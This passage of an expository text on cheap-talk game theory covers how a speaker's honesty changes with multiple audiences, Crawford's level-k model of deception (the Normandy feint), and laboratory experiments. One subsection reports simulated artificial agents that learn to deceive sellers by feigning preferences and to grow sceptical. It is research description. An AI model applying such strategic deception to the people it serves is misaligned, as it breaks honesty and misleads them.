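v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0.

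An incentive to lie in even one state destroys the truthful equilibrium. If the sender would lie only in state 2, she would say "state 1" in both states, and her message would carry no information.

If she would be honest with each listener alone, all four numbers are at least 0, so both sums are too, and she will be honest in public. The reverse isn't always true, because a sum can be positive when one of its parts is negative. She may tell both listeners together a truth she would hide from one of them, or even each of them, in private.

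### Five cases

Farrell and Gibbons sort the possibilities into five cases. They give only the algebra, so the payoffs below are illustrative.

| Case | v₁, v₂ | w₁, w₂ | Sums | Honest with Q alone? | Honest with R alone? | Honest in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 | yes | no | yes |
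| Subversion | 3, 3 | −5, −5 | −2, −2 | yes | no | no |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | no | no | yes |
| No communication | −1, −1 | −2, −2 | −3, −3 | no | no | no |

Full communication needs no rival at all. It would apply to a scout reporting to two teammates.

In one-sided discipline, Q's presence makes the speaker honest with R. She would like to mislead R, but the same lie would mislead Q, and that would hurt her more than misleading R would help. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm whose statements reach both investors and a competitor that is thinking of entering its market. If only the competitor were listening, the firm would always try to discourage it, so the competitor would learn nothing. If investors are listening too, and the firm cares more about informing them than about discouraging the competitor, the competitor can believe what the firm says.

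If the firm cares more about keeping the competitor out, the result is subversion, and investors can no longer believe its public statements either. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that letters of recommendation may lose credibility in the same way when their subjects can read them, and that negotiations between heads of state could become empty posturing if every word were public.

Mutual discipline requires the speaker to be tempted to mislead the two listeners in opposite directions. For example, a firm wants bond raters to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low. Neither would believe the firm in private, because it would always tell the raters that profits are high and the union that they are low. In the table, Q is the bond raters, R is the union, and state 1 is high profits. The payoffs would fit a firm that needs a good rating most when it is profitable, because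 it wants to borrow and expand, and needs wage restraint most when it is struggling. Opposite temptations do not guarantee public honesty, which would fail if the union's correct choice cost the profitable firm 4 instead of 1, making the first sum −1.

If one listener is always a teammate and the other is always a rival, both v's are positive and both w's are negative, so only one-sided discipline and subversion are possible. The scout who gains 2 from her teammate's success and loses 3 from her rival's is in the subversion case. If she gained 4 from her teammate's success instead, she would be in one-sided discipline. Mutual discipline is possible only when each listener is a teammate in one state and a rival in the other.

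These results assume that the speaker never randomizes. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, note that a speaker who randomizes can sometimes convey part of the truth in the no-communication case. Suppose the two states are equally likely, with v = (3, −3) and w = (−1, 2). The sums are 2 and −1, so she cannot be fully honest in public, nor can she be honest with either listener alone. However, in state 1 she can say "state 1" half the time and "it could be either" the other half, while in state 2 she always says "it could be either".

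After the vague message, state 1 has a probability of 1/3. If Q gains twice as much from being right in state 1 as in state 2, Q is indifferent between actions 1 and 2 and can choose action 1 two-thirds of the time. If R's gains are the same in both states, R chooses action 2. In state 1, the speaker then gets 2 from either message. In state 2, she gets 1 from the vague message (−1 from Q and 2 from R) and would get 0 from the lie "state 1", so nobody gains by changing strategy.

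### What a private line is worth

The radio example can show how much the speaker gains or loses by speaking in public, again with illustrative payoffs. The depot is equally likely to be at either site. Without information, both listeners drive to site 1, say because the road is better. The scout gets 3 when her teammate reaches the depot. When her rival reaches it, she loses 1 in one version and 5 in the other.

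| Scout's average payoff | Rival's success costs her 1 | Rival's success costs her 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in public | 2 | not an equilibrium |
| Silence | 1 | −1 |
| Private line to her teammate | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If the sender gains 3 when her teammate finds the depot and loses 1 when the rival does, a truthful public message gives her 3 − 1 = 2 whichever site holds the depot. If she is silent, each listener finds the depot half the time, so she averages ½ × 2 = 1. If she tells only her teammate over a private line, the teammate always finds it and the rival finds it half the time, so she averages 3 − ½ = 2.5.

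When the rival's success counts as −5, both sums are 3 − 5 = −2, so the listeners cannot trust a public report. Silence gives ½ × (−2) = −1, and the private line gives 3 − 2.5 = 0.5.

Privacy is thus worth only 0.5 to her against the less harmful rival, because she can speak honestly on the public channel anyway. Against the more harmful rival it is worth 1.5, because her only alternative is to say nothing useful. If she has no private line, she and her teammate might still try to use a code on the public channel that the rival can't read.

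The less harmful rival gets an accurate report from a sender who would prefer to mislead it. The rival can rely on that report only if it knows that the teammate is also listening and roughly how much the teammate's success is worth to the sender. If the rival thought it was the only listener, it would ignore the report. The model assumes that everyone knows all the payoffs and reasons correctly from them, so it doesn't cover lies that succeed because the rival reasons badly.

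### When the speaker would rather say nothing

A speaker who could be honest in public may still prefer silence. Her listeners always prefer honesty, because better information can only help them if, as assumed here, neither listener's gain depends on the other's choice. Farrell and Gibbons note that a listener who had to worry about the other's response might prefer to be thought uninformed.

With one listener, the speaker prefers honesty too. If the listener believes her, she can get him to take either action, including the one he would have taken without information, so she can't be worse off than if he were uninformed. The argument also works when two listeners would make the same choice if uninformed, and Farrell and Gibbons call such a game coherent. In an incoherent game, the uninformed listeners would choose differently. No believed public message could produce that pair of choices,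 so the argument fails.

Their example is a boss who knows which of two employees will be promoted. Each employee would stay if she expected the promotion and leave if she knew her colleague would get it. Each thinks she has an even chance, and cares more about not missing the promotion than about leaving if she won't get it, so both stay if the boss says nothing. Suppose the boss gets 3 when the future manager stays and loses 1 when the other employee leaves. An honest announcement then earns the boss 3 − 1 = 2, while silence earns 3 whoever is promoted. This is a case of mutual discipline, so the employees would believe a public announcement, but the boss prefers to say nothing.

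Silence is harder to maintain when it benefits the scout only on average. In another version of the radio game, the uninformed teammate drives to site 1 and the uninformed rival to site 2. The teammate's success adds 6 to the scout's payoff at site 1 and 2 at site 2, while the rival's success subtracts 5 at site 1 and 1 at site 2. Telling the truth gives her 1 at either site. Silence gives her 6 if the depot is at site 1 and −1 if it is at site 2, for an average of 2.5. But if she finds the depot at site 2, she does better by saying so. Her listeners can believe her, because claiming site 2 when the depot is at site 1 would give her 0, while silence would give her 6. They would then take silence to mean site 1, and she would lose the advantage of staying silent. She could keep it only if, before looking for the depot, she gave up the means to report.

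Farrell and Gibbons use a similar argument to explain why honesty should prevail in coherent games, even though pooling is always an equilibrium too. Suppose everyone expects the scout to say nothing useful, and both listeners plan to drive to site 1. If she finds the depot at site 2 and the rival's success reduces her payoff by only 1, she can report this and explain that convincing them benefits her if the report is true but would hurt her if it were false. The listeners can check this reasoning against the payoffs, so they have little reason to ignore her. An equilibrium that survives such speeches is called neologism-proof. In coherent games with a separating equilibrium, pooling is almost never neologism-proof.

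In coherent games, Farrell and Gibbons also expect speakers to choose to speak publicly under mutual discipline and privately to the friendlier listener under subversion. The boss might avoid public statements and offer only private assurances, which neither employee could believe.

### When private talk works and public talk fails

With two states, a speaker who does not randomize reveals either everything or nothing. A third state lets her reveal part of the truth. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) extends the model to three states and three actions, and studies equilibria in which the speaker reveals one state but does not distinguish between the other two.

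Full honesty still carries over from private to public talk, since the sum for each state must still be at least 0, but partial honesty may not. McLean finds a case she calls mutual subversion, in which the speaker can tell each listener something in private but nothing when addressing both together.

Her example is an organizer who seeks support from two sponsors for a project. The project may be One, Two or Three, and only the organizer knows which. Sponsor Q likes One, accepts Two and would try to sabotage Three. Sponsor R likes Three, accepts Two and would try to sabotage One. With illustrative numbers, the organizer's payoffs when each sponsor acts on the true project are:

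| Project | From Q | From R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Two | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Three | −3 | 1 | −2 |

Suppose the three projects are equally likely, and each sponsor prepares for Two whenever it remains possible. In private, the organizer can tell Q "One" if the project is One and "not One" otherwise. If Q hears "not One", it prepares for Two, which earns the organizer 1 if the project is Two and does no harm if it is Three. The organizer can likewise tell R either "Three" or "not Three". Over both conversations, the organizer earns 1 for project One, 2 for Two and 1 for Three, an average of 4/3.

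The organizer loses 2 by publicly revealing One or Three, so it would rather hide either project. Revealing only whether the project is Two also fails if Q responds to "not Two" by preparing for Three and R by preparing for One, because each would then be preparing to sabotage. A public statement therefore conveys nothing, so both sponsors prepare for Two and the organizer averages 2/3. McLean shows that this problem cannot arise when both private conversations reveal the same state.

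She also finds that a speaker with at least three possible states can sometimes do better by choosing between public and private talk after learning the truth. Listeners can draw conclusions from that choice, so the choice is itself a message. With three listeners, it may take two of them to keep the speaker honest. For example, a politician tempted to tell voters what they want to hear may be truthful only if foreign investors and the European Union are both listening. If he would gain 5 by lying to voters and lose 3 with each of the others, he would lie with only one of them listening but not with both.

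### Reporting a quantity

Many reports concern an amount rather than a choice between a few sites. Goltsman and Pavlov let the state be any number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. For example, an analyst might know how much money a programme needs and report it to two committees that each fund part of the work. In their main examples, the analyst wants each committee to choose exactly the true number and suffers a loss equal to the square of each error. Committee i wants to choose the true number plus a bias bᵢ. A biased committee still wants its spending to rise with the need, so it is only partly a rival.

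Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel had solved the one-listener version in 1982. The analyst can report the exact number if the bias is 0, but otherwise she can credibly report only a range. In this example, she can convey nothing if the bias is 1/4 or more in either direction. Goltsman and Pavlov show that a public speaker behaves as if she faced one listener with the average of the two biases.

With biases of 0 and ½, the analyst can tell the unbiased committee everything in private and the other nothing. In public the average bias is ¼, so she cannot tell either of them anything, which is subversion. With biases of −½ and ½, private talk fails with both committees, but the average is 0 and she can report the exact number in public. If she exaggerated it by Δ, her loss would be

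(Δ − ½)² + (Δ + ½)² = 2Δ² + ½,

which is smallest when Δ = 0. An exaggeration that corrects one committee's spending makes the other's worse by more.

Between these extremes, public talk informs the biased committee better and the unbiased one worse than private talk does. When one committee has a bias of 0 and the other has a bias between ¼ and ½, the analyst can publicly convey only which of two ranges contains the number. Goltsman and Pavlov's 2008 working-paper version shows that she does better talking publicly if the second committee's bias is below about 0.29, and privately if it is above that.

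Mutual subversion cannot occur in this model because if neither bias is large enough to prevent private talk, their average can't be large enough to prevent public talk. McLean's sponsors, unlike the committees, object to different projects, which a single average bias cannot represent.

### Combining public and private messages

Goltsman and Pavlov also let the speaker combine public and private messages. In one example, the biases are 0 and ¼. The analyst publicly announces "low" if the number is below about 0.73 and "high" otherwise. After "high", she privately tells the unbiased committee the exact number. After "low", she tells neither committee anything more.

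Her average payoff is −0.129, compared with −0.135 for the best public equilibrium and −0.146 for the best private one. Because the biased committee overspends, she is tempted to say "low" when the number is high. But saying "low" now prevents her from giving the unbiased committee an exact figure, so the lie leaves that committee less accurately informed. Because the announcement is public, she also cannot tell one committee "high" and the other "low".

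Sending a private message can itself be a public signal, so an eavesdropper who cannot read the message may still learn from the fact that it was sent. In an example from the 2008 version, a firm can meet its lender in private but can't meet all its shareholders, who see whether a meeting takes place but do not hear what is said. The firm calls a meeting only when business is very good or very bad, and tells the lender which. In the numerical version of this example, both listeners have a bias of ¼, so neither public nor private talk conveys anything on its own. Combining them does convey information, and raises the speaker's payoff from about −0.292 to −0.266.

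Goltsman and Pavlov found no advantage in combining public and private messages in Farrell and Gibbons's simpler model. For every equilibrium they could find that used both, a purely public or purely private one was at least as good.

### A laboratory test

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested the five cases on 48 Princeton students. They believed it was the first experiment of its kind. A computer tossed a fair coin. The speaker saw the result and sent the message "Heads" or "Tails", and each listener then chose between two actions. The students played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 rounds in groups of three, with new partners and roles each time. They earned points that they exchanged for money.

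Each three-person game combined two of the earlier two-person games, so Battaglini and Makarov could measure the effect of adding a listener. The table shows how much the speaker gains or loses when each listener chooses correctly, first for heads and then for tails. Trust is the share of messages that a listener acted on as if they were true. The theory predicts that truth and trust will both be 100% in the first three rows and 50% in the last two, because a message that reveals nothing about a fair coin is true half the time. Each percentage comes from 64 decisions.

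| Case | Speaker's gain from listener 1; listener 2 | Truthful messages | Trust by listener 1 | Trust by listener 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 10, 10; 25, 25 | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 25, 25; −15, −15 | 92% | 97% | 17% |
| Mutual discipline | −10, 20; 20, −10 | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| Subversion | 10, 10; −15, −15 | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| No communication | −15, −15; −20, −20 | 56% | 55% | 70% |

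The speakers responded to the audience much as the theory predicts. In the two games of mutual discipline, they told the truth 43% and 63% of the time when they faced one listener, and 94% of the time when they faced both. Speakers alone with a rival told the truth in 72% of rounds, and adding a teammate who mattered more raised this to 92%. Subversion lowered truth-telling from 97% to 80%, still far above the predicted 50%. With only one listener, too, speakers told the truth 60% of the time in rounds where the theory predicts 50%, so some seem reluctant to lie even when lying would benefit them.

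Under one-sided discipline, 92% of the speaker's messages were true and the rival could safely have believed her, but it followed only 17% of them. A listener who did that would choose correctly only about 22% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that rivals saw their own conflict with the speaker and forgot that the teammate's presence gave her a reason to be truthful. That doesn't fully explain the figure, because the same kind of rival followed 56% of messages when it was alone with the speaker. A listener who ignores messages will agree with about half of them by chance, so rivals who followed only 17% usually acted as if the speaker were lying.

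Teammates made a similar mistake under subversion. They followed 97% of messages when they were alone with the speaker and 22% when a rival was also listening. Battaglini and Makarov count this drop in trust as support for the theory, but trust fell far below the predicted 50%. Since 80% of the messages were true, the teammates would have done much better to believe them all.

The students made fewer mistakes in the three-person games as the rounds went on, most clearly where a listener's own relationship with the speaker was misleading about the game as a whole. But they played each of these games only four times, too few to tell whether the mistakes would have disappeared. In a second experiment, *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences: An Experiment* (2013), Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues also found that a public audience makes speakers more honest, though much less than the theory predicts.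 The sums v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ therefore seem to predict whether another listener will make a speaker more honest better than they predict how honest she will be or whether anyone will believe her.

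## Why would a rival who expects lies still be fooled?

In a zero-sum game, a speaker gains nothing from cheap talk if the rival is the only listener and both sides reason correctly. Yet people do lie to their enemies, and the lies sometimes work. The economist Vincent Crawford explains this by assuming that some people think only a few steps ahead, which changes what even the most careful speakers and listeners should do.

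### An announcement before an attack

An attacker can strike at Calais or Normandy, and a defender can guard only one of them. The attacker first announces where he will strike. Unlike the scout, who reports a fact, he is describing his own plan and can still change it. Then the two sides choose at the same moment. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and an unguarded Calais is the better prize:

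| Attacker's gain | Defender guards Calais | Defender guards Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes Calais | 0 | 1.4 |
| Attacker strikes Normandy | 1 | 0 |

Without an announcement, either side would lose by being predictable. If the defender guards Calais with probability 7/12, the attacker earns an average of 1.4 × 5/12 = 7/12 by striking Calais and 7/12 by striking Normandy. If he strikes Calais with probability 5/12, the defender loses an average of 7/12 wherever she puts her troops. These two strategies are therefore an equilibrium.

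An announcement cannot improve the attacker's result, for three reasons:

1. The defender can ignore his words and go on guarding Calais with probability 7/12. He then averages 7/12 whatever he says, so no message earns him more against a defender who reasons correctly.
2. He can secure 7/12 himself by making his words meaningless, for instance by always saying "Calais" and striking there with probability 5/12.
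3. If his words did carry information, they would hurt him. Suppose he struck Calais 60% of the time after saying "Calais". A defender who knew this would guard Calais and lose only 0.4 on average, so he would do better to make his words meaningless again.

The defender therefore has nothing to gain by listening. The salvage robot benefited from lying about cargo that didn't exist even when nobody believed it, but only because both robots wanted to avoid each other, whereas a defender wants to be where the attacker is.

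### The Normandy deception of 1944

*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Allied invasion of France. Before D-Day, the Allies assembled a fake army with dummy tanks in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would land at Calais. The Germans put too much of their defence there, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford treats the dummy tanks as cheap talk because they cost so little compared with an invasion, though he admits that the real history was much more complex.

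He wants to explain why the Germans paid attention to an easily faked message from an enemy, and why the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, did not pretend to aim at Normandy and then attack Calais, the more valuable target.

Hendricks and McAfee had already modelled the operation with messages that are costly and unreliable. In their model, the attacker divides real forces between two sites, the defender sees an imperfect signal of the division, and some deception succeeds even in equilibrium. Crawford objects that the Allies' fakery was cheap, and that a model with two identical sites cannot explain why they feinted at Calais and not at Normandy. He also doubts that both sides would have randomized in the proportions equilibrium requires in a battle they fought only once.

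### Levels of reasoning

Crawford instead assumes that many people reason through a small number of steps, and that number is a person's depth of reasoning. At level 0, an attacker tells the truth and a defender believes what she hears. A level-1 attacker expects a level-0 defender, so he says "Normandy" and strikes Calais. A level-1 defender expects that lie and guards the place the attacker did not name. A level-2 attacker expects her to do this, so he tells the truth. A level-2 defender expects the truth and believes him, and the pattern then repeats at higher levels.

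Crawford (2019) defends truth as the starting point in *Deceived while Rational?*, arguing that people who hear a message, even from an enemy, work out its literal meaning before considering the sender's motives. Gmytrasiewicz's planners also depend on a listener who starts by taking messages literally.

All of these attackers strike Calais, and they differ only in what they say. The table gives the attacker's gain for each pairing.

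| | Level-0 defender believes | Level-1 defender inverts | Level-2 defender believes | Level-3 defender inverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-0 attacker says "Calais" | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Level-1 attacker says "Normandy" | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Level-2 attacker says "Calais" | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Level-3 attacker says "Normandy" | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |

An attacker who is exactly one level deeper than the defender always wins. Going deeper than that can fail. A level-3 attacker gets nothing from a level-1 defender because he tells the lie she expects, while a level-0 attacker beats her by telling the truth, which she is too suspicious to believe. The attacker therefore needs a good estimate of the defender's depth, but he doesn't need to be certain. Saying "Normandy" and striking Calais earns more than 7/12 whenever the chance that she will believe him exceeds 5/12, or about 42%.

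Crawford finds an example of a deceptive truth in Luo Guanzhong's novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the dreadful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits on the Huarong Road and lights campfires. Cao Cao recalls the military maxim that you should make a show of force where you are weak, concludes that the trap is on the main road, and takes the Huarong Road into the ambush. The fires marked Kongming's true position, and they fooled Cao Cao because Kongming reasoned one level deeper than he did.

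### When even a careful defender loses

Crawford's model also includes sophisticated players, who know how common each type is but not which type they are facing, so they respond to the whole mix. The other attackers can be grouped into truth-tellers and liars, and the other defenders into believers and inverters.

Take the following made-up shares, with three liars for every truth-teller and three believers for every inverter.

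| Player | Share of their side | What they do | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-telling attacker | 20% | says "Calais", strikes Calais | 0.21 |
| Lying attacker | 60% | says "Normandy", strikes Calais | 0.63 |
| Sophisticated attacker | 20% | says "Calais", strikes Normandy | 0.85 |
| Believing defender | 45% | guards the place named | −1.04 |
| Inverting defender | 15% | guards the other place | −0.28 |
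| Sophisticated defender | 40% | always guards Calais | −0.20 |

A sophisticated defender who hears "Normandy" guards Calais, because she knows that only liars say "Normandy". If she hears "Calais", the speaker is equally likely to be a truth-teller, who will attack Calais, or a sophisticated attacker, who will attack Normandy. She would lose an average of 1.4 × ½ = 0.7 by guarding Normandy, but only 1 × ½ = 0.5 by guarding Calais. She therefore guards Calais and loses to the sophisticated attackers, but she still does better than any other defender.

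The sophisticated attacker can predict this. If he says "Calais" and strikes Normandy, he beats the believers and the sophisticated defenders, who make up 85% of his opponents, and he earns 0.85. If he says "Normandy" and strikes Calais, he wins the bigger prize but only against the believers, so he earns 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63. He therefore feints at Calais and lands in Normandy, as the Allies did.

The answer depends on the mix of player types. With the same three-to-one ratios, Crawford calculates that the Normandy pattern holds if believers make up less than 58% of defenders and sophisticated players less than 26% of attackers. With 60% believers, 20% inverters and 20% sophisticated defenders, the reverse feint would earn 0.84 and the Normandy plan 0.80. Crawford suggests that so many believers may be unrealistic. In his 2019 lecture, he goes further and rules out any sensible equilibrium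 in which sophisticated speakers go for the bigger prize, but his earlier conditions allow one when believers are this common.

If sophisticated players are common on both sides, they have to randomize again, and every type averages the same 7/12 as in the game without messages. Deception is profitable in this model only when there are enough people who reason just a few steps, although listeners who reason further can also lose.

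### What people do in the laboratory

Crawford assumes the share of each type, so it matters whether real people split into these types. In most of the experiments, the speaker gives a biased report of a number, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. The speaker and listener therefore share some interests, unlike the attacker and defender.

In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) found that speakers revealed more about the truth than the most informative equilibrium allows, and that listeners relied on messages more than they should have. The players' average payoffs were still close to the equilibrium prediction.

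In *Pinocchio's Pupil*, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009) ran a similar game with 60 students at Caltech and tracked some of the speakers' eyes. In each of 45 rounds, the speaker saw a number S from 1 to 5 and sent a number to the listener, who then chose an action A from 1 to 5. The listener's payoff was 110 − 20|S − A|^1.4, and the speaker's was 110 − 20|S + b − A|^1.4. The bias b was 0, 1 or 2, and listeners knew it. For example, if b and S were both 2, an honest report that the listener believed gave the speaker about 57 points and the listener 110. A believed report of "4" reversed those payoffs.

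When b was 0, speakers almost always told the truth and listeners believed them. When b was 1, the most informative equilibrium lets the listener learn only whether the number is 1. But the students reported the true number or, more often, one or two above it, so a higher message still suggested a higher number. When b was 2, no equilibrium conveys any information, yet the correlations between numbers, messages and actions were still around 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

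Levels of reasoning can explain this pattern. A level-1 speaker adds b to the truth, a level-1 listener subtracts b, and a level-2 speaker adds 2b. Each message still rises with the true number until it reaches the ceiling of 5, so some information gets through. Wang and colleagues classed 18% of speakers as truthful level 0, 25% as level 1, 25% as level 2, 14% as sophisticated and 18% as equilibrium players.

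A reluctance to lie could also make people too honest. The speakers' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which could reflect guilt or mental effort, but where they looked suggests effort. With a bias of 2, speakers who paid more attention to the listener's payoffs changed the number by 0.88 on average, compared with 0.71 for those who paid less attention. Guilt should have made the more attentive group lie less. Speakers also looked about five times as long at the payoffs for the true number as at those for each of the others, so they may have had trouble imagining what the listener didn't know. According to the published version, *Pinocchio's Pupil* (2010), a listener who could have seen these eye movements would have earned 16 to 21% more.

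Later work found the same excess honesty, though its size depends on the game. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, observed it in Taiwanese students, but behaviour was closer to equilibrium with only three possible numbers. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reviews the evidence and describes speakers who naively add some amount to the truth, which lets listeners infer more than the theory predicts.

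The evidence is weaker for pure rivals. In Battaglini and Makarov's experiment, speakers mostly told the truth to a lone rival, but the rival followed their messages only slightly more often than chance. People therefore seem more inclined to tell rivals the truth than to believe them.

A speaker also has to estimate how suspicious the listener is, and people do this only when the listener's suspicion is obvious. In two experiments in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying* (Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues, 2017), participants played pirates who had to hide from an imaginary explorer which of four treasure maps was genuine. They could not lie, but they could choose a true hint that pointed to the wrong map, one that fitted every map equally well, or a helpful one. In the first experiment, 120 students learned how many of the six crew members who might be giving the hint were deceivers,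 a number the explorer also knew. Raising it from one to five made no detectable difference to the hints they chose. In the second, which analysed 76 participants, the instructions stated outright whether the explorer expected a hint from a teammate or an opponent. Participants misled a trusting explorer far more often than a suspicious one, though the uninformative hint remained the most popular overall.

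### A buyer who hides what he wants

Artificial agents can arrive at deception through the same nested reasoning. In *Emergent deception and skepticism via theory of mind*, Schulz, Alon and colleagues simulated a buyer whose actions reveal his tastes to a seller. They gave both agents a nested form of theory of mind, the ability to reason about another agent's beliefs and wants. They had the agents maximize their rewards but did not tell them to deceive or to be suspicious.

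A seller who knows what a buyer likes can use that knowledge against him, so the buyer has reason to consider what each action will reveal. In Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, a buyer with theory of mind anticipates what the seller will infer and feigns interest in the item he likes less. A seller who can reason about the buyer's motives for doing this becomes sceptical and stops drawing conclusions from the buyer's behaviour.

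Schulz and colleagues measured deception using mutual information, which is how much a buyer's actions reveal about his preferences. In a made-up example, a buyer is equally likely to prefer either of two items and picks his favourite 90% of the time. A seller who sees his choice can raise her probability that he prefers that item from 0.5 to 0.9, and the choice carries about 0.53 bits of information. If the buyer instead picks each item half the time whatever he prefers, his choice carries no information, and a seller who understands this keeps her estimate at 0.5. Savvy buyers in the simulation reduced this information, and suspicious sellers reinterpreted or discarded the signals.

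The simulation shows that nested reasoning and self-interest are enough to produce both behaviours, at least in a simple task where the designers supplied the reasoning. It doesn't show that agents without built-in models of each other would learn the same thing. Deeper reasoning also isn't always an advantage. Alon reports that agents with a high level of theory of mind resist bluffs better but also see intentions in random or harmless behaviour, so they act as if they were paranoid. An agent facing a deeper reasoner may need a defence that doesn't depend on reasoning as deeply.

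### A suspicious rival and a trusting teammate

On a shared channel, a rival's excessive suspicion can make the truth profitable. Let t be the chance that the scout's teammate takes her report at face value and r the chance that her rival does. Otherwise, each drives to the site she did not name. With a gain of 2 from the teammate's success and a loss of 3 from the rival's, she expects

truth: 2t − 3r

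lie: 2(1 − t) − 3(1 − r).

The speaker does better by telling the truth whenever 6r is less than 4t + 1, where t is the chance that her teammate believes her and r is the chance that her rival does. If her teammate always believes her, she should tell the truth unless the rival is more than 83% likely to believe her too. With the same teammate and a rival who believes her half the time, the truth earns 0.5 on average and a lie loses 1.5.

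In Battaglini and Makarov's game of one-sided discipline, a true message would have been worth 10 points to the speaker if both listeners had believed it. At the levels of trust in the experiment, it was worth nearly 22, because the rivals rarely acted on what they heard.

### Do opponents learn?

All these gains depend on listeners who make predictable mistakes. Once a rival learns that the scout usually tells the truth, r rises and the scout's advantage disappears. A defender who has fallen for one feint may not fall for the next. Crawford himself jokes that even amoebas can learn an equilibrium if they play the same game often enough. On this view, deception succeeds against inexperienced rivals, and equilibrium is still the right guide to what experienced ones will do.

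The students in *Pinocchio's Pupil* did move towards equilibrium when they had a reason to exaggerate, but only slightly over 45 rounds. In the main version of the game, they changed partners between rounds, so a listener who learned how speakers behave in general still didn't know whether the next one was truthful, a simple liar or someone planning a double bluff. Crawford's sophisticated defender has the same problem. She knows the exact share of each type in the population, but not which type of attacker she faces. An enemy can also prolong the uncertainty by acting like a friend until a lie is valuable enough.

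Learning may remove the advantage of lying without removing naive listeners. Crawford suggests that sophisticated players will become more common as long as they do better than the rest. Their numbers should stop growing once every type does equally well, or a little earlier if sophisticated reasoning takes extra effort. Nothing then drives out believers and inverters, but attackers also gain no advantage by lying. Much of the objection therefore holds for populations that play the same game for a long time.

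The reply is stronger for encounters that happen once. The Germans could not practise defending against D-Day, and people in a new situation have to rely on reasoning instead of experience. But the speaker has the same difficulty, because he has no record of how this listener responds to this kind of lie. He has to use other, only loosely similar conflicts to estimate how many levels deep she reasons, and if he is wrong by one level, she will anticipate the lie.

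## How should a listener treat a speaker who may be an enemy?

A listener who can't tell whether a speaker is a friend or an enemy should weight each report by the probability that the speaker is a friend, and update that probability as he learns whether earlier reports were true. A friend is a speaker who gains when the listener succeeds, and an enemy is one who gains when the listener fails. The probability is easy to calculate if enemies always lie. It is harder to calculate if they tell the truth until a lie would help them most, and it may be impossible if the speaker reasons more deeply than the listener.

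### Combining a report with other evidence

In a made-up example, a driver must choose between two roads, left and right, and a depot is equally likely to lie on either. A scout who knows where it is radios "left". The driver thinks there is a 25% chance that she is an enemy. A friend would tell the truth and an enemy would say the opposite. If q is the chance of an enemy, then

Pr(left | "left") = ½(1 − q) / [½(1 − q) + ½q] = 1 − q,

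so the driver should give the left road a probability of 75%.

He also has a sensor that is right 85% of the time, and it points right. Only two possibilities fit the scout's report:

| Possibility | Probability after the report | Chance that the sensor points right | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, depot on the left | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.1125 | 35% |
| Enemy, depot on the right | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.2125 | 65% |

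The driver should now go right, and the chance that the scout is an enemy has risen from 25% to 65%. If the sensor had pointed left, the chance that the left road is correct would have risen to 94%, and the chance that the scout is an enemy would have fallen to about 6%.

The driver follows his sensor in both cases. The scout's report can change his choice of road only if she is more reliable than the sensor, which requires q to be below 15%. At q = 50% he learns nothing about the road from the report, though he can still learn something about the scout by comparing it with the sensor.

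Under the formula, the driver should do the opposite of what the scout says when q is above 50%. This works only as long as enemies always lie. If q is 75% and an enemy expects the driver to do the opposite of what she says, she can tell the truth one time in three. Half of all reports are then true (0.25 + 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.5), so the driver can do no better than guess.

This rule is a special case of the belief update with messages, with a sincerity term of 1 for a friend's true report and 0 for an enemy's. The general version also allows for other explanations of a message. Gmytrasiewicz (2020) adds the possibility that a foreign power has hacked Joe, the friend who reports the weather, so that his report could be false despite his good intentions. According to UIC Engineering's *Modeling deception*, a plain-language account of this research, a speaker's physical actions are also evidence.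 If a scout says "left" and then goes right, the driver has good reason to doubt her.

### Learning a speaker's habits

The driver knows how friends and enemies talk, but a real listener may have to learn this. In *Telling Friend from Foe*, Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2021) began to develop a Bayesian treatment of sincerity and deception. The listener in their 2023 work counts messages, and can learn that a source is unreliable without considering why.

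In the worked example, after one message that agrees with the listener's sensor, the listener assigns probability 0.57 to the source being always right, 0.33 to it being right half the time, and 0.10 to it being always wrong. For a new question with two equally likely answers, the listener should therefore expect, before checking its own sensor, that the source's answer will be right with probability 0.57 + ½ × 0.33 = 0.73.

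Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz tested this listener on the tiger game, sending it the same message at every step. The messages reduced its uncertainty regardless of how accurate its hearing was or how often the tiger changed sides. But uncertainty also falls when a listener becomes surer of something false, so this result alone doesn't show that the messages made its beliefs more accurate.

The listener also learned randomly generated message frequencies, both with the exact calculation and with a particle filter, which takes less computation because it tracks only a sample of the possibilities. None of the tests included a speaker with something to gain, so they support the method only against a liar whose habits stay the same.

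### An enemy who waits

*A Theory of Credibility* (1985), by the economist Joel Sobel, models a listener who repeatedly relies on a speaker who may be a friend or an enemy. An enemy may tell the truth for a while to build trust before exploiting it.

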